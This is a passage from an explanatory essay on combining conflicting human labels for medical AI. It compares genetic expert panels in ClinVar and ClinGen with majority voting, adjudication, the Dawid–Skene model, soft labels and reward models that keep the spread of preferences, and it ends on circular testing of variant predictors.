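The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined how these panels work and accepts their classifications as valid scientific evidence when companies apply for approval of genetic tests. According to the FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for ClinGen Expert Curated Human Variant Data*, a new panel first adapts the 2015 criteria to its gene and tests the adapted criteria on variants whose status is already known. A ClinGen committee then decides whether to approve the adapted criteria.

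The new rules mostly replace general wording with numbers. The panel for inherited heart muscle disease lowered the frequency that is enough on its own to classify a variant as benign from 5% of gene copies to 0.1%. The 2015 guideline also treats a variant as more likely to cause disease when it is much more common in patients than in other people. The heart panel accepts a count of patients instead: two patients with a consistent condition count as supporting evidence, six as moderate and 15 as strong.

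The tests of these rules are weaker than an AI researcher would like. *Adaptation and validation of the ACMG/AMP variant classification framework* describes how the heart panel tried its draft rules on 60 variants in the gene *MYH7*. Two members reviewed each variant, and the whole panel discussed the ones they disagreed about. The panel then changed the rules in response to the controversial variants, so results on those 60 don't measure how well the final rules work on new ones. In *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines for Germline DICER1 Variant Curation*, another panel tested its rules on 40 variants. It counted 26 of them as known to be pathogenic or benign, largely because laboratories had classified them that way in ClinVar. The panel was therefore checking its rules partly against laboratory classifications that it would later have the power to overrule.

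An approved panel classifies a variant in stages. A curator collects the evidence and marks which criteria it meets. Software combines those criteria into a provisional label, which the curator can accept or challenge. Two experts then usually review the case without seeing each other's verdicts, and the full panel takes over if they disagree or doubt a rule. At least a majority of the panel must agree on the final label. If no label gets a majority, the panel can leave the variant unclassified or choose the more cautious option, such as "uncertain significance".

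An expert panel may settle a disagreement by voting, although ClinVar never does. Unlike the submitting laboratories, the panel's members have all seen the same evidence and use the same rules. They also publish their reasons and any decision to depart from the calculated label.

A laboratory can challenge the panel's classification by submitting a seriously different one. The panel then has three months to contact the laboratory and compare evidence. If the panel changes its mind, it must update ClinVar within a month.

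### Is a panel better than a vote?

Panels can rule on only a small share of variants. *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* (Shah, Farris and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,527 variants classified by 37 panels as of June 2025, about 0.2% of the variants ClinVar held in April 2026. But the panels concentrate on cases where a ruling is useful. *Application of variant curation expert panel specifications resolves uncertainty* (Hadler, Parsons and Spurdle, 2026) describes a list of 440 *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants, about half of them in conflict in ClinVar and the rest queries from clinics. The panel for these genes has settled 142 so far and is still reviewing the others.

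Panels are also slow. The panel behind *Specifications of the ACMG/AMP variant curation guidelines* formed in 2018 and met every two weeks, but its rules for the cancer gene *ATM* didn't come out until 2024. The *DICER1* panel took about four years. A panel's old rulings can also keep overriding newer work. ClinVar's *Submitter list* shows 7,431 expert-panel submissions, dated August 2019, from ENIGMA, an international group that studies *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*. ENIGMA's newer ClinGen panel may have reviewed some of these variants since, but any record it hasn't replaced still outranks every laboratory's submission.

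Interested parties could also capture a panel. Several members of the *ATM* panel work full-time for diagnostic laboratories, and it would be hard to do without them because laboratories hold much of the unpublished evidence. ClinGen requires members to declare their interests, and nobody should be the main judge of a variant when the evidence is thin and comes from their own laboratory or company. Members with a conflict should step aside if the panel votes, but they don't have to if it reaches a consensus, which a persuasive member could do much to shape. ClinGen also hopes to have only one panel per gene, so a laboratory that disagreed with a panel's decision would have no other panel to turn to.

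The risk would be greater in AI if a developer chose the adjudicators for a benchmark its own model has to pass. ClinGen's rule about evidence suggests a safeguard in which people who built the model or wrote the disputed label could explain their reasoning but not make the final decision.

We can't tell from this whether panels are right more often than a majority of laboratories would be. One could test this by taking variants that later evidence has settled beyond doubt and comparing how often the panel's earlier ruling and the majority's were correct.

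### Adjudication and voting in AI labels

Researchers in medical AI usually use a clinical report or the majority opinion of several readers as their reference standard, according to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. They have also compared voting with adjudication, and the best-known comparison concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes.

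Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale, then discuss every image they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had caught 74 to 82% of the cases that the final grades classed as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

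The specialists had no new evidence to share, but they often changed their minds because of a detail that someone had missed or misread. For example, dust on the camera lens can look like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, an early sign of the disease. The specialists also found that the official definitions left gaps between grades, and many disagreements ended once they agreed on more precise definitions. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had no chance to resolve their disagreements this way.

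Adjudicated labels also made the AI model's improvement look larger. Krause and colleagues gave the model sharper images and measured how well it separated eyes with at least mild disease from healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score improved by only about 1% when judged against majority votes, but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated labels. A team using majority votes might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the trouble.

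Developers can get much of this benefit without adjudicating every label. Krause and colleagues trained the model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary labels. They used adjudicated labels only for the 3,737 images that guided their design choices and for the final test.

The study's design favours adjudication, because the adjudicated grade is also the standard for judging the majority vote. If the specialists talked one another into a mistake, a correct majority vote would be counted as wrong. A different kind of scan, or a record of whose sight got worse, would be a more independent check, but such checks are uncommon in some areas. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* examined 44 studies of AI that looks for infection around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was either someone's reading of the same image or impossible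 to identify.

Newer work on text gives more reason for caution. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), annotators looked for errors in medical text, then medical experts and fact-checkers adjudicated. The annotators mostly found no error, while both groups of adjudicators mostly found one. The groups worked on different selections of text, which may explain part of the difference. But when two adjudicators happened to judge the same passage, they often disagreed. The paper recommends treating their judgments as another view of the data rather than as the truth.

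Adjudicators may also decide that they cannot pick one answer as correct. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a researcher re-examined 183 items from tests of AI judges without seeing the official labels. On most of them, at least one of two AI judges had contradicted the label. For 36 of the 183, about a fifth, the final verdict was that both answers were acceptable, neither was, or nobody could tell. The researcher belonged to the study team and knew the study's purpose, so outsiders should repeat the exercise.

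*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and argues that an adjudicator's label is just one more expert opinion. To see when that would matter, suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently.

- They all agree on the right answer 51.2% of the time and on the wrong one 0.8% of the time. They split two to one on the remaining 48%.
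- When they split, the majority is right 80% of the time, so voting gives the right label for 51.2% + (0.80 × 48%) = 89.6% of items.
- An adjudicator who is right 85% of the time and replaces the vote on every item brings accuracy down to 85%.
- The same adjudicator, ruling only on the splits, raises it to 51.2% + (0.85 × 48%) = 92%.

The gain depends on the adjudicator's accuracy on the disputed items, which are probably harder than average. If the adjudicator were right on 75% of them, overall accuracy would fall to 87.2%, and the developer would get more accurate labels by counting votes.

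Adjudicators should do better if they can see why the raters disagreed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, a senior blood specialist saw both experts' answers side by side, with their evidence and comments, and could search the same patient records. The specialist also recorded the type of each disagreement. Because the study had only one adjudicator, it can't show how often another senior specialist would have ruled the same way. Developers could find out by sending a random sample of disputed items to a second adjudicator.

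### Who can overrule a value judgment?

Better eyesight, better evidence and long experience are good reasons to let one expert overrule another about whether a photograph shows disease, but they don't give a senior psychiatrist the same right to overrule Psychiatrist C about how often a chatbot should remind people that it is an AI. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends fixing the problem when raters disagree because of inattention or unclear instructions, but recording and studying the disagreement when it arises because the task draws on their personal beliefs.

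Expert panels in genetics also make value judgments. Hadler and colleagues' panel wrote its rules assuming that a pathogenic *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* variant raises the lifetime risk of breast cancer more than fourfold. A variant that roughly doubled the risk, from 12% to 25%, would fall well short of that threshold, however good the evidence. The panel is now using seven variants with unusual levels of risk to work out how its rules should handle such cases. The FDA's recognition covers only variants that are highly likely to cause disease.

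The panel at least chose its threshold openly and applies the same one to every variant. But the women who must decide about scans or surgery have the most at stake, and ClinGen's 2015 list of recommended panel members includes no patients. AI developers would face the same problem if they left Psychiatrist C's question to a panel of psychiatrists. They could ask the people who use the product before setting a policy. They should still keep C's original score in the dataset, because C didn't make a mistake.

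## Statistical ways to combine labels

Adjudicators can't review every item in a large training set, so developers usually merge the raters' votes with a formula. The right formula depends on why the raters disagree. Some may be better judges than others, some may be careless, and some may want different things from the chatbot.

Suppose three physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a criterion. One, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. The other two, each right 60% of the time, say no. A majority vote gives "no". A statistical model that weights each physician's vote by reliability gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. A soft label records the share of physicians who said yes, which is one third.

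### Majority vote

Majority voting treats the three physicians as equally accurate. If they make their mistakes independently, this panel's majority will be right on about 79% of items, whereas the best physician alone would be right on 90%, because the other two can outvote her when she is right.

Voting also discards the margin by which a label won. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking AI systems, points out that when a single vote decides an item, dropping one rater can flip its label. If two systems have similar scores, a few flips can change which one ranks higher.

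Majority voting is reasonable when there is a correct label and the raters are about equally good at finding it. It gives the wrong label whenever the minority is right, and a dataset that keeps only the winning label doesn't show where this happened.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working on patient records, where different observers can record the same fact differently. They wanted to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the patient's true answer. Their model has three parts:

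- a hidden true label for each item
- the overall frequency of each true label
- a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability of each answer the rater might choose, for each possible true label.

A confusion matrix contains more information than a single accuracy figure. Here is an invented one for a strict physician.

| True label | Physician says "met" | Physician says "not met" |
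|---|---|---|
| Met | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Not met | 0.02 | 0.98 |

When this physician says "met", the odds that the answer really meets the criterion rise by a factor of 35 (0.70/0.02). When she says "not met", the odds fall by a factor of only about 3.3, because she often rejects answers that meet it.

The true labels and the confusion matrices are both unknown, so the algorithm starts with a guess at one and uses it to estimate the other. The first guess is often the majority vote for each label. The algorithm then updates the matrices and the labels in turn until the estimates barely change.

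**Step 1: estimate the true labels.** For each item, the algorithm calculates

P(true label is c) = (frequency of c × each rater's probability of giving their answer if c is true) / (the same product, summed over all possible labels)

If half of all answers meet the criterion, and each of the three physicians is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the product for "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 and the product for "no" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.80.

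**In step 2, the algorithm estimates the raters' error rates.** It counts each probability from step 1 as a fraction of a label. Suppose a physician graded four answers whose probabilities of "met" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. She marked the first two "met" and the others "not met". The four probabilities add up to 2.4 true "mets", and the two answers she marked "met" account for 1.7 of them, so the algorithm estimates that she recognises a good answer 71% of the time (1.7 / 2.4). It re-estimates the frequency of each label in a similar way, then returns to step 1.

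The first step works like the geneticists' probability model for scoring evidence. A vote from the physician with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from a physician with 60% accuracy multiplies them by 1.5. On the geneticists' scale, the first vote counts for 3 points and each of the others for about half a point, so overruling the more accurate physician would take six of the less accurate ones. As in genetics, the result also depends on a prior. If only 20% of answers met the criterion, the same three votes would give "yes" a probability of 0.50.

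### Where Dawid–Skene breaks down

The model estimates each rater's reliability from how often raters agree, so it needs more than two raters. Two physicians who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of votes, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: how often the true answer is yes, and two error rates for each physician. Three physicians give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough in principle. Two raters per item can also be enough if the pairs keep changing within a larger pool.

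HealthBench usually had two physicians per case, and few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. The model would probably have little to correct there, even if it could estimate their error rates well.

It also uses the same confusion matrix for a rater on all kinds of items, so it averages the error rates of a cardiologist who is excellent on chest pain and poor on rashes. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so when two raters share a misconception, their agreement makes both look accurate.

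Under this model, a minority's label can prevail only if its members have a good record on other items. If there is no single truth, people who consistently hold an unusual view will seem incompetent. For example, Psychiatrist C gave nearly every chatbot response a 2 for boundaries, so the model would give those scores almost no weight.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to separate these causes by splitting labeling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, and passing lapses such as tiredness. One example of a difficult item is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. They found evidence of all three kinds of error in a set of language puzzles. They also extend the model to tasks where each rater may have a different true answer, and provide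 a test of whether a dataset fits one shared truth or several, which developers could run before choosing a formula.

### Soft labels

To use soft labels, a developer trains the model to match the vote shares by minimising the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

where p(c) is the share of raters who chose label c, and q(c) is the probability that the model gives it.

For the three physicians, p is 1/3 for "yes" and 2/3 for "no". A model that predicts those shares has a loss of 0.64, while one that is 95% sure of "no" has a loss of 1.03. With a hard label of "no", only the "no" term remains, at full weight. The loss is then 0.41 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, so training on the hard label pushes a model towards certainty even though the physicians disagreed.

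Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people legitimately disagree, the vote shares are the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. They trained small classifiers on three datasets, using hard and soft labels separately, with ten random seeds for each setup. The datasets were ChaosNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), POPQUORN (how polite a text is), and a set of ambiguous photographs from CIFAR-10H.

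| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | Distance from human votes, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, hard cases | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the vote shares exactly. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the figures in the table give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. All three reductions were statistically significant, but the only significant difference in accuracy was the gain on ChaosNLI.

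The reduction in distance is unsurprising, because soft-label training minimises almost exactly that quantity. Accuracy is a fairer test, and soft labels lowered it little or not at all. Soft-label models were also more likely to be uncertain about the items that people disagreed on, though on ChaosNLI the correlation between model and human uncertainty rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

These datasets had between 7 and 100 votes per item, and a medical dataset might have two or three. If a third of all physicians would say yes to a question, a random panel of three will have exactly one yes vote only 44% of the time. In 30% of panels nobody says yes, and the soft label is as overconfident as a hard one. With two physicians per case, a soft label can only be 0, one half or 1. These errors may average out over thousands of similar items, but the label on any one item is a poor estimate of how physicians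 overall would vote.

Soft labels also give careless votes full weight. If a third of specialists mistake dust on a lens for an early sign of eye disease, a soft label trains the model to assign that mistake a probability of one third. The label estimates the share of physicians who would say "yes", whereas the Dawid–Skene figure of 0.80 estimates the probability that "yes" is correct. A developer who trains a model on soft labels shouldn't present its output as the probability that an answer is correct.

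### NUTMEG: careless raters and real differences

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model meant to remove careless labels without removing real disagreement. The model assumes that each group of raters has its own true label for an item. Raters give their group's label when they are paying attention and otherwise answer according to a personal habit, such as always choosing "polite". The model estimates each group's label and how often each rater pays attention.

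They first tested it on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five votes each. They varied how often the two groups truly disagreed, and set the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%.

Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related models recovered the majority group's labels well, but recovered the minority's less accurately as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of each rater's carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that detects careless raters but assumes each item has a single correct label.

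Small groups need many more votes per item. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five votes per item gave 92% accuracy on its labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 didn't match that, probably because many items had no minority rater. With five random votes per item, about 59% of items would have no votes from a 10% group, compared with 17% for a 30% group. Developers could solve this more cheaply by deliberately assigning minority raters to items than by collecting more votes from everyone.

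Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings from POPQUORN and grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's votes better than models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on the raw votes. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than any other. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups didn't differ systematically on that task and that raters disagreed for more individual reasons, such as whether vulgar language makes an encouraging remark offensive.

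Developers would have the same difficulty with experts. They have to specify the groups before using NUTMEG, and the obvious groups may be the wrong ones. Medical specialty explained almost nothing about who disagreed in HealthBench, and nobody records whether a psychiatrist puts safety or warmth first. Developers could group raters by how they vote, but Ivey and colleagues didn't test that.

### Rankings that don't depend on who voted

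Evaluation has a slightly different goal from training. A developer comparing six chatbots may not need the right label for every answer, as long as the chatbots would rank in the same order with different raters.

Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL for this purpose. It uses the same confusion matrices and the same two steps as Dawid–Skene, but keeps the resulting probability instead of rounding it to a single label. If the three physicians' votes give "yes" a probability of 0.80, the chatbot gets 0.80 of a point. A majority vote would give it 0, and rounding the probability would give it 1. A chatbot's score is the average over all its answers.

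Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on four sets of human ratings. One set is MT-Bench, in which 65 people compared answers from six older chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers. Another contains medical research summaries from six systems, with two raters for each summary. To measure stability, they repeatedly dropped some raters and recorded how much each system's rank changed. Lower values are better throughout this table.

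| Measure | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in rank, MT-Bench | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| Movement in rank, medical summaries | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Score error, 3 votes per item (simulated) | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Score error, 5 votes per item (simulated) | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Score error, 40% hostile raters (simulated) | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

STABLEVAL gave the steadiest ranking on MT-Bench, where each answer had about seven votes. It did worse than a simple majority vote when the simulation had three votes per item, and also in the medical data, which had two raters. Many expert datasets have about that many labels per item. Ordinary Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every simulated setting.

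The benefit on MT-Bench was also modest. With all raters included, the three methods ranked the six chatbots in the same order, though the scores differed. Vicuna, in fourth place, scored 0.478 under majority voting and 0.622 under STABLEVAL. The other two datasets compared only two systems each, and every method ranked them with perfect stability.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, as an alphabetical ranking of chatbots would be. If most raters favour long answers, a method that gives the same ranking whichever raters take part doesn't remove their bias, and makes it harder to notice.

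### Scoring against an uncertain answer key

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues studied AI models that identify skin conditions from photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered possible, out of 419. Earlier researchers turned these rankings into an answer key by giving each dermatologist's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and keeping only the condition with the most points.

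In one of their cases, six dermatologists examined photographs of a growth. Five of them listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. If tied conditions each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33. The correct label would then be haemangioma, and an AI model's answer of melanoma would be marked wrong, even though five of the six dermatologists had listed it.

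Stutz and colleagues instead use a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all plausible given the rankings. In this case, haemangioma and melanoma sometimes swapped places. They then score an AI model against every draw. One model's three best guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma, and contained the leading condition in 70% of draws. Another model's guesses included both, and contained the leading condition in every draw.

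In at least a quarter of cases, the leading condition changed noticeably from draw to draw. A model's overall accuracy varied by up to 4% between the best and worst draws, enough to affect a developer's choice between similar models. When Stutz and colleagues also checked whether the models found the second and third most likely conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the models ranked differently.

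These results depend on a setting in the statistical model for how reliable the dermatologists are. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range. Their method also can't easily separate uncertainty about the labels from uncertainty caused by information missing from the photograph. More or better-trained dermatologists would reduce only the first kind.

*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), also led by Stutz, found a related problem with AI models that list possible conditions. Developers adjust the length of the list so that it contains the right condition a chosen share of the time. When the researchers used voted labels to tune the lists to 72%, coverage of the experts' actual opinions fell short of that target by 10% on average. They closed the gap by tuning on labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' opinions.

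When an answer key is extremely uncertain, a score against it is almost meaningless. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that an expert may then do no better than someone who labels at random. If physicians divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, the majority on a panel of three depends on who happened to be on it, and even the best physician could match that majority only half the time.

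### What a reward model does with conflicting preferences

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking or who rated it. Training on every vote doesn't change this. If two thirds of physicians prefer Answer A to Answer B, A's score ends up about 0.69 above B's. The gap reflects how the vote split, but the model can't represent two kinds of physician who want different answers.

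*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how such a reward model compromises when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but isn't in the training data, such as the rater's identity, income or mood. The paper proves that the model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers chosen evenly at random, and a model flexible enough to learn any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions.

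Borda count can pick a different winner than a majority vote. Suppose a chatbot can answer the man with back pain in three ways: advice alone, advice with questions, or questions alone. Suppose also that 60% of the physicians rank the answers in that order, while the other 40% rank advice with questions first, questions alone second and advice alone last. Advice alone wins the majority vote. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, advice with questions wins the Borda count, averaging 1.4 points per physician to 1.2 for advice alone.

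| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Advice with questions | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Questions alone | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Most physicians prefer advice alone to either alternative, but the reward model gives advice with questions the highest score. Advice with questions may be a good compromise, but it scores highest only when the training data include the third answer, which no physician ranked first. Without that answer, advice alone would win by 60% to 40%.

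If the votes matched these shares, the recipe that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement would remove both pairs involving advice alone. The reward model would then learn that advice with questions beats questions alone, but nothing about advice alone, the answer that most physicians wanted.

Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US financial aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10, mentioning them is better by an average of 1.2 points per user. But users prefer leaving them out in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave them out.

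A better algorithm can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons don't contain enough information to recover average benefit, because a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. Developers would have to ask how strongly raters feel, for example by using the points that physicians could attach to their reasons. But counting strength gives more power to people who have extreme preferences or who exaggerate.

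Raters can already gain by exaggerating under Borda count. If the 60% who want advice alone falsely rank advice with questions last, the win rate of advice with questions falls to 40% and advice alone wins. Physicians paid to rate answers may have little reason to do this, but a company or campaign group that supplied many of the raters might.

### Reward models that keep the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model learns an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer. When raters prefer answer a to answer b, the loss is

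loss = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A wide spread means that people's opinions of the answer differ a lot, and more data won't necessarily narrow it.

They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. When the researchers mixed the two without marking for the model which was which, the share fell to 0.53. A developer who saw this drop would know that the raters were judging by different standards, and could then look at the answers with the widest spread in scores.

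The spread doesn't show why raters disagree, though. Careless raters confused by an answer could produce the same spread as careful raters who disagree over values. More recent work, such as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also models the variation around each score.

The developer must still decide which answer the chatbot gives. The developer could choose the answer with the best average rating, avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, or have the chatbot respond differently to different users. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system, even those who never label anything, should have a say in such decisions, including how much weight each group's preferences get.

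### Why ClinVar doesn't average

ClinVar could blend conflicting classifications instead of listing them, but a blend would often hide the most useful fact about the disagreement.

Suppose nine laboratories call a variant benign and a tenth, which has tested a large affected family, calls it pathogenic. A majority vote gives "benign". A soft label assigns 10% to "pathogenic", although perhaps nobody thinks that is the probability. If the nine laboratories are each right 80% of the time and the tenth 99% of the time, the Dawid–Skene model puts the probability of "pathogenic" at about 0.04%, assuming that both labels are equally common beforehand. The model weights the tenth laboratory's label by its accuracy across all variants, so it doesn't account for the family data the laboratory has on this one.

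ClinVar can leave the conflict open because a geneticist can read the submissions and contact the laboratory, but a training algorithm needs a number. Averaging is also less risky for AI answers because the raters have usually all seen the same conversation, so a lone dissenter is less likely to have evidence that the others lack.

AI developers could store labels the way ClinVar does, keeping each rater's vote and identity. They could then calculate a label whenever they need one and change the formula later. They might use Dawid–Skene for factual questions with several raters per item, and soft labels or separate labels for each group of raters for matters of taste.

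Individual experts' votes are hard to recover once a dataset has blended them. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists on a public dataset. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of 318 suitable cases, but the researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses came from which dermatologist. They managed this for only 78 cases, which were harder than the 240 they had to leave out.

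## When agreeing labels are not independent

Dawid–Skene and most other ways of combining votes assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose three physicians each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and all three say "yes". If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the physicians judged independently, the probability that "yes" is right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.985

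If the second and third physicians copied the first, there is only one judgment, and the probability is 0.80. The dataset contains the same three votes whether or not they copied.

The higher figure depends on an assumption that statisticians call conditional independence. It means that once you know the true answer, knowing one rater's vote doesn't help you predict another's. Independent raters still often agree, because they are all looking for the same answer, but they don't tend to make mistakes on the same items.

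Raters' errors can be correlated even when the raters don't copy each other. Suppose three physicians all get the easy half of the questions right, but each is right only 60% of the time on the hard half. Each physician's overall accuracy is 80%. When all three agree, they are right 95% of the time, rather than the 98.5% expected if their errors were independent, because they tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. Physicians who all learned the same outdated rule would also tend to make the same mistakes.

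### When one laboratory's verdict was evidence for another

The 2015 guideline let geneticists count another laboratory's classification as evidence. Under criterion PP5, a laboratory could claim one supporting criterion if a reputable source had recently called the variant pathogenic but hadn't made its evidence available. Criterion BP6 did the same for benign variants. This made some sense because a laboratory that had tested a large family might have evidence that others couldn't see.

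In the *LDLR* example, laboratory A gives the variant 5 points and calls it uncertain. Laboratory B has the same evidence but accepts a criterion that A rejected, and submits "likely pathogenic" without giving its reasons. Under PP5, A could add a point for B's verdict, reach 6 points, and change its own label to "likely pathogenic". That extra point would rest entirely on evidence that A had already counted or rejected. ClinVar would then show two laboratories in agreement, and the variant would go from one star to two.

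In 2018 ClinGen advised laboratories to stop using both criteria, because they could count the same evidence twice without anyone inspecting it. Expert panels have followed the advice. *The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel*, for example, excludes both criteria for seven genes linked to inherited immune disorders. The drawback is that when a laboratory has useful family data it can't share, other laboratories can no longer count its verdict as evidence.

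Dropping PP5 and BP6 didn't stop labels from influencing one another. One of the moderate criteria for the *LDLR* variant is that a different change at the same amino acid is an established cause of disease. If the classification of that other change is wrong, the error carries over to the classification of the new variant.

The same caution applies when a developer tests classification software against another laboratory's labels. Mitev (2026), in *A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms*, proposes treating a single laboratory as a comparison and not as the truth. Mitev, who works for a company that develops such software, would weigh that laboratory's verdict alongside expert-panel rulings, experiments, population data, computer predictions and other laboratories' submissions to ClinVar. But the laboratories probably used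 the population data and predictions to reach their verdicts, so agreement among all these sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

### The loop between predictors and labels

Developers use ClinVar's classifications to train many of the programs that predict which missense variants are harmful. Geneticists use the predictions as evidence for new classifications, which they submit to ClinVar. Developers then test their programs on labels from ClinVar.

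Suppose a program predicts that a harmless variant is damaging. A laboratory has 5 points of other evidence that the variant is pathogenic. The prediction adds a sixth, so the laboratory submits the variant to ClinVar as "likely pathogenic". A year later, the developer compares the program's predictions with ClinVar's new entries and counts this prediction as correct.

Predictions can also repeat evidence that a geneticist has already counted. Some programs use population frequency as an input, and some were trained on known pathogenic variants at the same position in the protein. For the *LDLR* variant, such a program's prediction would partly repeat the evidence behind the two moderate criteria. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* warns that this double counting gets worse when predictions carry more weight,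 as ClinGen now allows for some programs. The paper recommends programs that don't use population frequency directly, but finds the overlap with criteria about critical parts of the protein harder to remove.

Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, distinguish two ways a test of a predictor can be circular. Variant-level circularity occurs when the test includes variants the predictor was trained on. Gene-level circularity occurs when the test variants are new but come from genes in the training data, so the predictor can score well by relying on which genes had mostly pathogenic labels.

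A program can predict a variant's label fairly well using only earlier labels from the same gene. In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested 60 predictors on 10,456 variants that had entered ClinVar or a similar database after October 2021. They also built a baseline that scored each variant by the share of earlier variants in its gene that were labeled pathogenic. The baseline's AUROC, the probability that a random pathogenic variant scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.74. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best predictors reached 0.92.

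Rastogi and colleagues then kept equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, which would reduce the baseline to guessing. Many predictors scored lower on this balanced set, but those never trained on disease labels did not. Balancing left only 2,140 variants, about a fifth of the original set. It may also overcorrect, because some genes tolerate changes better than others. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) reports a related problem in large AI models trained on genomic data. Their scores are inflated because pathogenic variants are more common in some parts of the genome.

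### Why later ClinVar entries are a weak test

Developers often test a program on variants that entered ClinVar after its training data ended. This prevents the program from memorising the test labels, but it doesn't make the evidence behind those labels independent.

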